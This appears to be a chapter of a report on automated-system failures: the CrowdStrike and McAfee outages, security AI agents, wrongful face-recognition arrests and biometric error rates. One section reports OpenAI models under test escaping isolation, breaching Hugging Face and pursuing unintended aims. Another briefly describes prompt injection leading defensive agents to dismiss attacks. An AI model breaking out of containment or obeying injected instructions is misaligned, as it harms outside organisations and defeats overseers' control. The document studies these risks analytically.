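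The evidence does not establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often credit him with it. He could not launch anything himself, and the officers above him might also have waited for radar confirmation. The account of his reasoning comes mostly from interviews he gave years later, in which he said he had been far from certain.

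## Failures of cyber defence software and agents

The Soviet warning computer could only alert Petrov, but security software often acts by itself, and its maker can change its behaviour on millions of computers within minutes. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. That fault was in rule-based automation, but security companies are now giving some of the same work to AI agents, and there is much less public evidence about how those fail.

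### What the CrowdStrike sensor does

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon sensor on each computer. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware. From there the sensor can detect when programs start or change files, and can block them, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). It also loads early enough to catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs do. But an error in the kernel can stop the whole computer, while a serious error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program.

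CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. New versions of the program, including its learned models, went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between these releases, CrowdStrike sent small files of detection rules so that the sensor could recognise new attack techniques without new code. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 of these rule updates a day. Customers could not control when the rule updates arrived.

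### The twenty-first field

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs pass data to each other. Rules of this type had 21 fields, each holding a pattern to compare with one piece of information about an event. But the code that collected the information supplied only 20 pieces.

The missing 21st value did no harm for months, because every rule had a wildcard in that field, meaning that any value would do. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which had a specific pattern there. The next time Windows reported a relevant event, the sensor looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list into the wrong part of the computer's memory, and crashed Windows.

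Several checks could have caught the mismatch:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases for the new rule type | Every test rule had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test in March 2024 | The test rule was designed to match any value |
| Four rules released in March and April | They also had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Software that validated each new file of rules | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |
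| Microsoft's certification of the sensor | It covered the rule files current at the time, not later ones |

The validation software compared new rules with a written definition of the rule type, which wrongly specified 21 values. The software therefore contained the same error it was meant to detect, much like the two trading safeguards that relied on one price feed. Loading the new rules into a working sensor would probably have exposed the problem at once. CrowdStrike skipped this step because it trusted the validation software, the March test and the four earlier releases.

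### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike sent the file to all its customers at once, at 04:09 UTC, and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Only Windows computers that were online during those 78 minutes and ran a recent version of the sensor could receive it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. But CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the 500 largest American companies, and many ran critical services. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled operations. At the House hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

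Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet connected, but it did not repair those that had crashed. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the corrected file. Technicians had to delete the bad file by hand, and on some encrypted machines they first had to find a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair method on 22 July, and by 29 July about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online.

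### Why the type of algorithm mattered little

None of the parts that failed was a learned model. Engineers wrote the rules, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from the sensor's AI, and Meyers testified that AI did not decide to release them. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in clearing its AI products, but its account is convincing because a sensor that reads a missing value will crash whether a person or a model wrote the pattern.

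CrowdStrike had released the sensor's learned models more slowly and carefully than the rules. A faulty model sent to every customer's kernel in one session could have done just as much damage. In an ordinary program, the same bad rule would probably have crashed only that program. Releasing the rule to a small group first, as CrowdStrike now does, would have limited the number of crashes. For this kind of accident, a buyer should therefore ask what the software can do to the computer and who controls its updates before asking whether it contains AI.

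There are good reasons for both kernel access and fast updates. Meyers pointed out that customers who delay an update also delay their protection against the newest attacks. Some competitors say that vendors should send such updates to software outside the kernel, while CrowdStrike says that Windows does not yet allow a robust product to work entirely without kernel access. Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. The outage doesn't settle it, because nobody has published a comparable figure for the intrusions that fast updates prevented.

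Sending each update to everyone at once is harder to defend. Swalwell told the hearing that another security company, Symantec, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates in stages, adding an automatic way to undo them and removing code from the kernel. CrowdStrike was familiar with staged releases because it already used them for its sensor program.

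### When antivirus software removed part of Windows

In April 2010, the security company McAfee sent out an update meant to detect a virus that attacks Windows system files. The update mistook one of those files, svchost.exe, for the virus. Windows uses this file to run many of its background services, so when McAfee's software quarantined it, some computers restarted repeatedly and others lost their network connection.

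The false alarm occurred on Windows XP with Service Pack 3, according to US-CERT's official alert *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010). McAfee admitted it had not tested the update on that version of Windows with one of its main business products, as Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010) reports. It blamed a recent change to its testing process.

McAfee said that the update affected less than half of 1 percent of its business customers but would not say how many computers that meant. Some outsiders guessed as many as 300,000, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. An executive at another technology firm expected each repair to take about 30 minutes of manual work. If both guesses were right, the repairs took about 150,000 hours.

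McAfee's software mistook a harmless file for a threat, whereas CrowdStrike's crashed before it could classify anything, so a lower false-alarm rate would have prevented only the first accident. But both companies had the same trouble repairing the damage. Many businesses used a central McAfee tool to update all their computers, and it seems to have spread the faulty update faster, according to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*. The tool could not undo the damage because the affected computers were no longer on the network. When an automatic update disables the machines it reaches, they may have to be repaired one at a time.

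### Agents that investigate and contain

Companies buy security agents mainly because analysts have more alerts than they can read. In March 2025, Microsoft introduced agents to sort reports of phishing (fraudulent e-mails), investigate possible data leaks and manage user accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity*. Microsoft, which sells the agents, says they reduce repetitive work and free analysts for more complex threats, but this claim is not evidence of how often the agents are wrong.

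Suppose someone logs in to an accountant's account from abroad at 3 a.m. and downloads 4,000 files. An agent might look up her previous log-ins, check whether she has booked a trip and review the account's other activity. It could then close the alert, pass it to an analyst or disable the account.

The agent might reach the wrong conclusion. It could find a user's travel booking and close the alert even though a thief has her password, or miss the booking and lock her out. A language model can also output details that are not in the logs and then base its next steps on them. An analyst who reads only the agent's summary is unlikely to notice. Thapa and colleagues illustrate the risk with a hypothetical assistant at an electricity company. The assistant draws on documents an attacker has altered and recommends an unsafe but plausible switching operation, which a tired operator accepts because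 it seems to follow procedure.

An agent that contains threats can also stop legitimate business. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the loss that containment would prevent, and C the cost of interrupting legitimate work. Containment is worth it on average if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that

p > C / (C + L)

In a hypothetical example, an intrusion would cost $1 million, wrongly disconnecting a laptop would cost $1,000, and wrongly disconnecting the payment server would cost $250,000. The agent should disconnect the laptop whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.1 percent, but the server only when that chance is above 20 percent. An agent that uses the same threshold for both will disconnect laptops too rarely, servers too often, or both.

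The calculation also treats each mistake as separate. If an agent took a routine software update for an attack, it might disconnect every laptop that installed it, and the company would lose far more than $1,000 per laptop because nobody would be left to do the work. A limit on how many machines the agent may disconnect in an hour would prevent this, much as a limit on the whole basket would have stopped Citigroup's order. But it would also slow the agent's response to a real attack that spread quickly.

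Digital Watch reports that banks, hospitals and operators of critical infrastructure are cautious about full autonomy because of false alarms and accidental shutdowns, but it doesn't cite a case in which a security agent caused one. The McAfee accident, which caused the same kind of harm, is well documented but didn't involve an agent.

The last type of failure is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. Defensive agents are unusually exposed to it. An agent that sorts phishing reports reads attackers' messages all day, whereas an office assistant may only occasionally open a hostile document. If a defensive agent follows the hidden instructions, it might dismiss a real attack or cause an outage by disconnecting a healthy system.

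Better models may resist such instructions more often, but limiting what an agent can do helps even when the model follows them. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which includes narrow permissions, human approval for some actions and a way to reverse them. In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned that agents become more dangerous when connected to sensitive infrastructure, outside tools and internal permissions.

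### Agents that broke out of their tests

The clearest evidence of agents exceeding their authority comes from tests of their ability to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cyber security evaluations in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models got around the isolation, compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models also gained access to the systems of other outside organisations. Learned models generated these actions, which was not the case in the CrowdStrike and McAfee failures.

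According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the public models it hosts.

The behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and OpenAI considered it a failure of security and, equally, of alignment, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers did not intend (CyberScoop's *OpenAI*). Axios adds that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

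A company that gives an agent standing access to its network should take this seriously. A defensive agent may already have permission to read logs, run commands and disable accounts. If it pursued the wrong goal, it would start with much of the access that OpenAI's models had to break through barriers to gain in the test. OpenAI's slow reaction also suggests that a less specialised company might miss early signs of trouble.

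But the breach doesn't show that defensive agents in ordinary use are likely to attack anyone. The models were being tested for hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was for internal research only. OpenAI (2026) says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. This is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement, and those safeguards were not in place during the breach. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, for an analysis, but only of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out most of the weeks in which OpenAI missed the warnings.

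The breach also provides some evidence in favour of defensive AI. Hugging Face says that it detected and analysed the intrusion "largely with AI of our own". The company's business depends on AI, and it has not shown that people with older tools would have missed the intrusion, but its account describes a real attack rather than a product demonstration.

### Striking back at the wrong target

Some people might want defensive software to damage an attacker's computers as well as block the attack. Scharre's fear of a flash war is most plausible here, because the software could retaliate before anyone had established who was responsible.

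The Hugging Face breach shows how hard it can be to trace an attack to its source. The agents worked through many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and controlled the attack through public online services. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that Hugging Face had not determined which language model was behind the attack when it disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its role five days later. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI itself found out only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

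An automatic counterattack in those first days could have hit the public services that the agents were using and those services' other customers. Even if the software had correctly traced the attack to OpenAI, it would have retaliated against a company that had not ordered an attack. Between hostile countries, the mistake could be much worse, because a third country might route its attack through one of them to provoke the other.

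None of the failures described here was a case of automated retaliation. CrowdStrike and McAfee harmed their own customers, and OpenAI's agents were not responding to an attack by Hugging Face. The breach is good evidence that a defender may not know who is attacking it, but it is not evidence of how likely anyone is to build software that retaliates anyway.

Blocking a suspected attacker is less risky than wiping its servers, because a defender who blocks an innocent company can apologise and restore the connection. If the defender's software has wiped that company's servers, the damage may be permanent, and the company's own software may already have responded.

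## Wrongful identifications by face recognition

People whom police wrongly arrest may lose a job or a home before they receive any apology. Unlike most of the failures described so far, these arrests usually begin with a mistake by a learned model. Unlike missile crews, police officers often have weeks to check a match before they act on it.

### From a phone photograph to an arrest

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. Dillon sued in June 2026 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. Most of the public details come from his side, and the account below is what ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville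 Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges.

An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the pictures through FACES, a Florida system that held more than 38.5 million images by 2022, including mugshots and driving licence photographs. He reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features", but did not say how many other people the search had returned or how they scored.

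The investigating officer phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon denied everything and mentioned a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024 the restaurant's manager picked Dillon's photograph out of six and wrote that she was 100 percent sure. The investigator did nothing for six months, then applied for an arrest warrant, which a judge signed the next day. A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors dropped the charge about two months later.

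According to the complaint, the investigator did not tell the judge that the manager had called the suspect a regular customer, or that Dillon lived 300 miles away. He also left out Dillon's denial, the poor quality of the pictures and a search of number-plate cameras that found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. The camera search proves little, since Dillon could have travelled in another car. The manager's remark matters much more, because a man who lives five hours away is unlikely to be a regular, so her description of the suspect conflicted with her choice from the line-up.

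The police also never showed the girl any photographs or asked McDonald's who had placed the suspect's order, which was apparently made online. Jacksonville Beach police have said only that prosecutors decide whether to go ahead with a warrant. The sheriff's office told Action News Jax that it could not comment on the lawsuit (*Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*).

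### What the 93 percent measured

WIRED's *Wrongful Arrest Exposes Failures in One of the Oldest Police Face-Recognition Tools* points out that the 93 percent figure measured similarity, not the chance that police had the right man. That chance also depends on whether the real suspect is in the database.

If one stranger's picture in 5 million (an invented rate) scored 93 percent or more against the suspect's picture, a search of 38.5 million pictures would return about eight innocent lookalikes. If the database also held a picture of the suspect that scored as high, each of the nine candidates would have, on average, an 11 percent chance of being the right person. If the suspect were not in the database, every candidate would be innocent, but their scores would be just as high.

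High scores have been wrong in other cases. The same sheriff's office had Jalil Richardson arrested over a stolen car after an 85 percent match, although he lived 400 miles away in North Carolina and his time cards showed he was at work, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). In Reno, Nevada, a casino's software matched Jason Killinger to a banned customer with "100 percent certainty", according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. An officer arrested Killinger even though he was carrying a driving licence in his own name.

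### Why a line-up repeats the search

The manager's identification of Dillon depended on the face search, so it was not independent evidence against him. In a photo line-up, police place the suspect's picture among "fillers", which are pictures of people known to be innocent who look like the suspect. If police found the suspect through a face search, he was selected for his resemblance to the culprit. The fillers are matched to the suspect, so they usually look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who remembers the culprit well may therefore be especially likely to pick an innocent suspect.

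To put invented numbers on this, suppose that witnesses pick the real culprit 60 percent of the time. They pick an innocent suspect 5 percent of the time if he looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, but 40 percent of the time if he is a lookalike. Suppose also that before the line-up there was a 10 percent chance that police had the right man. If the witness picks him, and police had suspected him for some reason other than his face, the chance rises to

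(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

If a face search had produced him, it rises only to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 14%

Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that two witnesses picked Dillon, while the complaint describes only one. A second witness would strengthen the identification less than it seems, because both would be looking at the same lookalike.

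Detroit's police chief has acknowledged that going straight from a face recognition search to a line-up can taint the result. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups. An officer who compares the suspect's photo with the searched image by eye has much the same problem, because the software chose the photo for its similarity to that image. A useful check has to rely on something other than the suspect's face, such as fingerprints, bank records or the location of a phone.

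### Three other arrests

| Person arrested | Picture searched | Check police made | Check police skipped | Time in custody | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | Phone photographs of a screen, face in shadow | Line-up | Who placed the suspect's order | One night | Charge dropped; lawsuit pending |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | Grainy still from a shop's camera | Line-up | Where he was at the time | About 30 hours | Case dropped; $300,000 settlement |
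| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | Photograph on a fake identity card | Detective compared her with the footage | Her bank records | 163 days | Charges dismissed; lawsuit pending |
| Alvi Choudhury, England, 2026 | Still from a security camera | Officers compared photographs | Whether he had been in the area | Almost 10 hours | Released; civil claim |

The security contractor who picked Williams out of the line-up had seen the thief only in the shop's footage, so the line-up was little more than a second comparison of the same poor pictures.

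Lipps's case differed in that the photograph police searched may not have shown the suspect. Someone had used fake identity cards to steal from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one card through Clearview AI's software, which identified Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away. According to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, Fargo's police chief later said that his detectives had wrongly assumed the search also included surveillance pictures. He added that the photograph on a fake card might not show the person using it. Even a correct match to the card could therefore have led police to the wrong woman.

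Lipps says in her lawsuit that she has a neck tattoo, unlike the woman in the footage, and that no bank employee had identified her. She used her bank records to get the case dismissed, but by the time she got home she had lost her house and car. Fargo denies breaking the law and in December 2026 asked a federal judge to throw out her $10 million claim, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

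Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, a delay that had little to do with the software. Richardson spent 33 of his 86 days in custody waiting for his transfer to Florida. A false match with someone in another state can therefore do far more harm than an equally poor match with someone local.

*How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by Choudhury's solicitor, Gould, gives his client's side of the case. Thames Valley Police were investigating a burglary in Milton Keynes and searched the Police National Database, whose software makes more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others. The search returned a photograph of Choudhury that was more than four years old and was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. He lives in Southampton, about 100 miles from the burglary. The officers who came to interview him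 quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture of the suspect.

Under British procedure, both the operator and the investigating officer should have had a chance to reject this match. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the database by November 2025, but if Gould's account is right, there has now been at least one.

### "Only a lead"

Police usually reply that a match is only a lead. The Jacksonville sheriff said if anyone offered him a match as grounds for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. His staff called face recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox" and said it was wrong to assume that the technology had decided Richardson's case.

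Written police rules often say that a face recognition match is only a lead, but wrongful arrests have happened despite such rules. Jacksonville Beach's policy has called search results "strictly investigative leads" since 2022. ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* points out that Detroit adopted a similar warning four months before its officers arrested Williams. A Louisiana force had signed a contract with Clearview AI that required further research into each match, but it used a match alone to get a warrant for Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man who had never been to Louisiana. He spent nearly a week in jail.

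The rules also have a loophole. They tend to forbid arrests based solely on a match, so an officer who adds a line-up formally complies. The sheriff's office may be technically right that it used more than face recognition against Richardson, but the only other step anybody has identified was a line-up. Detroit has since closed this loophole.

The best evidence for the police argument comes from the Lipps case. According to her lawsuit, West Fargo police looked at the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it (Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, relaying a Fox News report). West Fargo had a policy against relying on a match alone. The neighbouring Fargo department, which had Lipps arrested even though she was innocent, has admitted that it had neither a written policy nor in-house training, but says its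 investigators also used other methods (Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*).

Courts may make the rule binding. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky held that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling let Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a fraudulent cheque, continue his lawsuit against a detective. It might not help Dillon, because a court could accept the line-up in his case as corroboration.

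Police also say that face recognition solves crimes, and it surely solves some. Biometric Update reports that a search had correctly identified Dillon in an earlier investigation. Dillon told Action News Jax that he accepted face recognition as a tool, but not as a replacement for police work. Solving crimes is a reason to keep using it, but not a reason to skip the checks, because a check that clears an innocent person will seldom clear a guilty one; the bank records that placed Lipps in Tennessee, for example, would not have helped the real thief.

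### How many cases there are

The ACLU keeps the best-known list of wrongful arrests in the United States. It had 14 people in April 2026 and 15 in June, after the group learned of Richardson. Attack of the Fanboy reports that by late September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, put the number at 16 or more. The ACLU's April list did not include Osorio or Harvey Murphy, although the ACLU had described Murphy's similar lawsuit in Houston in 2024, so the totals may depend partly on which claims the person counting accepts.

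All these figures are minimums, because people often do not find out that a face search led police to them. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, spent six months in jail in 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. A bank investigator had sent a suspect's picture to an e-mail list of police and private detectives, and somebody on the list ran a face search. Maryland police then left the search out of their warrant application, according to Yu and Wessler. Wessler has also said that some officers deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

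Even a defendant who knows about the search may be unable to challenge it. Jacksonville officers arrested Willie Lynch in 2015 over a $50 drug sale, after a face recognition match that the software rated as low-confidence. Lynch said he had been misidentified, but he could not get the records he needed to test the match. He is not on the ACLU's list, and an innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail sooner would probably not be on it either.

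The delays also make it hard to tell whether such arrests are becoming more common. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public, so the list for 2025 and 2026 is probably far from complete.

A list like this is not enough to calculate an error rate. FACES handles more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 190,000 in two years, and Florida police were responsible for three of the known wrongful arrests in roughly that time. That is one known wrongful arrest for about every 64,000 searches, but the ratio means very little because many searches lead to no arrest and nobody knows how many wrongful arrests are missing from the count. The share of arrests after a match in which police had the wrong person would be more useful, but nobody publishes the number of arrests that follow a match.

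The list cannot show that face recognition is usually wrong either, because it leaves out every correct match and every false match that an officer rejected. Most of the people on it are Black, which could reflect errors in the software, differences in whom police search for and arrest, or both.

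## Measured error rates of biometric systems

Unlike a list of wrongful arrests, a laboratory test can measure the error rate of facial recognition software, because the testers know in advance who is in each picture. In these tests, the best software now makes very few mistakes if the photographs are good and the right person is in the database.

### How NIST tests face recognition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, conducts the best-known tests. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on large collections of photographs that the developers never see. The collections include police mugshots, high-quality portraits and pictures taken at airport immigration desks.

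In a one-to-one test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it by face. NIST first finds the similarity threshold at which the software wrongly matches a fixed share of pairs of strangers, such as one in a million. It then counts how often the software fails to match two photographs of the same person at that threshold. If NIST did not fix the false match rate, a developer could claim very few failed matches by setting a low threshold.

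In a one-to-many test, the software searches for one face in a database of, for example, 1.6 million or 12 million pictures. One version allows a false match in 0.3 percent of searches for people who are not in the database and measures how often the software misses people who are, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*. Another version imitates police investigations and has no score threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the person is not in the database, a human reviewer has to reject every candidate, as the software company Neurotechnology explains in *FRVT 1:N Identification*.

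*NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech Wire, 2024) reports that in July 2024 an algorithm from NEC, one of the leading developers, missed 0.15 percent of the people it should have found. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest one-to-many results. A police force cannot use a high ranking to predict how many errors an algorithm will make on the force's own pictures.

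Patrick Grother, who presents NIST's work on face recognition, says in *Face Recognition* (June 2026) that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality problems are limited. He demonstrated this by placing a 2004 portrait of himself among pictures of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms found it from a photograph in full profile, though most or all of them failed on a few other pictures. The demonstration used only one man's face, but it shows that the best software can now handle difficult searches.

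Older face recognition software is far less accurate. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the pair a similarity score that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach, while an algorithm from 2014 gave it a score that 48 percent of pairs of strangers would reach. A police force that keeps its software for ten years therefore cannot rely on test results for newer software.

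Error rates also vary with age. Grother reports results for a 2024 version of Clearview AI's software, searching 1.6 million border photographs for people whose stored picture was ten years old. Among people first photographed as young teenagers, the software missed 15.5 percent of the females and 22.3 percent of the males. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. Some other algorithms did much better with teenagers.

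Poor pictures can cause false matches as well as misses. When Grother's team compared very small faces, one of them only 32 by 24 pixels, two different people could get a high score. Turning the head to the side also raised both kinds of error. A search with a poor picture can therefore return the wrong person with a high score, even though an officer might expect it to return nothing.

### How false matches grow with the database

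Suppose that a comparison between two strangers produces a false match with probability f. The chance that it does not is 1 − f. If a search compares a face with N strangers, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false match at all is (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^N

Apple claims that Face ID, which unlocks its phones, has a false match rate of about one in a million. That is very good for a phone that recognises one owner. The table applies this rate and two stricter ones to a city watchlist of 10,000 people (an invented size) and to the 19 million custody photographs on the British national database.

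| False matches per comparison (f) | Chance of a false match, city watchlist | Chance of a false match, national database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 17% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 2% |

At a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, a search of a national database with 19 million entries would return 19 false matches on average. A search of a watchlist with 10,000 entries would have about a 1 percent chance of returning a false match, but a live camera system repeats that search for everyone who walks past. If 50,000 people pass in a day, the system would produce about 500 false alerts. At a false match rate of one in 100 million, it would produce about five.

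The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that f is the same for everyone, but neither is true of real faces. Identical twins usually score high enough to count as the same person, and multiple births were 3.2 percent of American births in 2022. Some people also resemble many more strangers than others do. The average number of false matches per search is still N × f, but they are concentrated in fewer searches, so the formula overstates the share of searches that produce at least one.

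NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some one-to-many algorithms do not simply compare the search image with each database entry separately, so their error rates have to be measured in tests on large databases rather than calculated from the error rate of a single comparison.

### Differences between groups

NIST measures differences between groups using the same threshold for everyone. It compares portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth, because software is most likely to confuse these pairs. Bad lighting or a badly placed camera can cause more misses in some groups, but differences in false matches appear even in excellent photos. One possible reason is that developers trained the model on too few faces from a group.

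These differences can be large. Grother shows results for an algorithm from Innovatrics, with a threshold meant to give about one false match per 33,000 comparisons overall. The false match rate was about one in 24,000 for pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland, and about one in 1,550 for pairs of men in the same age group born in Ghana.

Searching a large database makes false matches more likely. In another of Grother's examples, the threshold allowed a false match in one search in 500 overall. With one algorithm, about one in 16 searches for East Asian women returned a false match with another East Asian woman, compared with about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to an East Asian woman's risk.

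Some algorithms have smaller differences. NIST (2019) found that the most equitable one-to-many algorithms were also among the most accurate, so a buyer may not have to choose between equity and accuracy.

### The British police tests

Two British tests published in late 2025 examined software that police use or plan to use. The first, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), covered the Cognitec algorithm used in the Police National Database. The laboratory took pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 images, nearly all custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's picture among those images and 3,914 without it.

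The table shows how often the software found the right person, and how often it returned a false match when that person was absent.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
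| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black volunteers was more than 100 times the rate for White volunteers. This ratio is imprecise because the White rate is based on very few false matches and its standard error is as large as the rate, but the difference was far too large to be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false matches in either group, but the software missed 13 percent of Black volunteers and 9 percent of White volunteers.

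People in the database are at risk because a false match may make them suspects. How many people from each group are falsely matched depends on whom police search for as well as on the software. The laboratory estimated the results at a threshold of 0.70 if the searches had the same mix of people as arrests in England and Wales. Black women would make up about 1 percent of the searches but 9 percent of the false top candidates, while White men would make up 69 percent of the searches and 29 percent of the false top candidates. When the searches were divided equally between the groups, Black women made up 37 percent of the false candidates.

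The national database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test. If the formula held, the 2.7 percent at a threshold of 0.80 would become 94 percent. But f clearly differs between groups, so it is better to do the calculation separately for each. This gives 4 percent for White people, 99 percent for Asian people and almost 100 percent for Black people, an average of 68 percent.

These are rough extrapolations. The test database contained equal numbers from each group, but the national one does not, and some people appear in it several times. The extrapolations still show why the zeros in the top row should not be taken to mean a true rate of zero. Finding no false matches in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08 percent, which would become about 8 percent on the national database. The uncertainty is greater still because the same 401 people account for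 all the searches.

The second test examined the IDEMIA algorithm that the Home Office chose for its new national matching service. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every correct match scored at least 3981 and no false match scored above 3051. Any threshold between the two scores produced no errors for any group. At a lower threshold of 2010, 5 percent of searches returned false matches. The rate was 6.6 percent for Black volunteers and 3.5 percent for White volunteers, but this difference could have been due to chance.

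The new software is clearly better, since both algorithms were tested on the same volunteers and much the same photographs. But those photographs were generally sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and stills from shop cameras may be very different. The gap between the two sets of scores may also shrink on the national database, where each search has about 100 times as many chances to find a close lookalike.

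### Live cameras in London

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from the London force's watchlist cameras between September 2024 and September 2025. The force scanned more than three million faces and put its false alert rate at 0.0003 percent, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. That is about ten false alerts, while the College of Policing's limit of 0.1 percent would allow more than 3,000.

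The false alert rate is low partly because the force divides the number of false alerts by everyone who walked past the cameras, and nearly all of those people were unlikely to trigger an alert. For someone stopped after an alert, the more relevant figure is the share of alerts that are false. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) says most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest, so there may have been about 2,000 alerts, roughly twice the number of arrests.

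| Ten false alerts divided by | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 million faces scanned | 0.0003% |
| 2,000 alerts (rough estimate) | 0.5% |
| 962 arrests plus the 10 false alerts | 1% |

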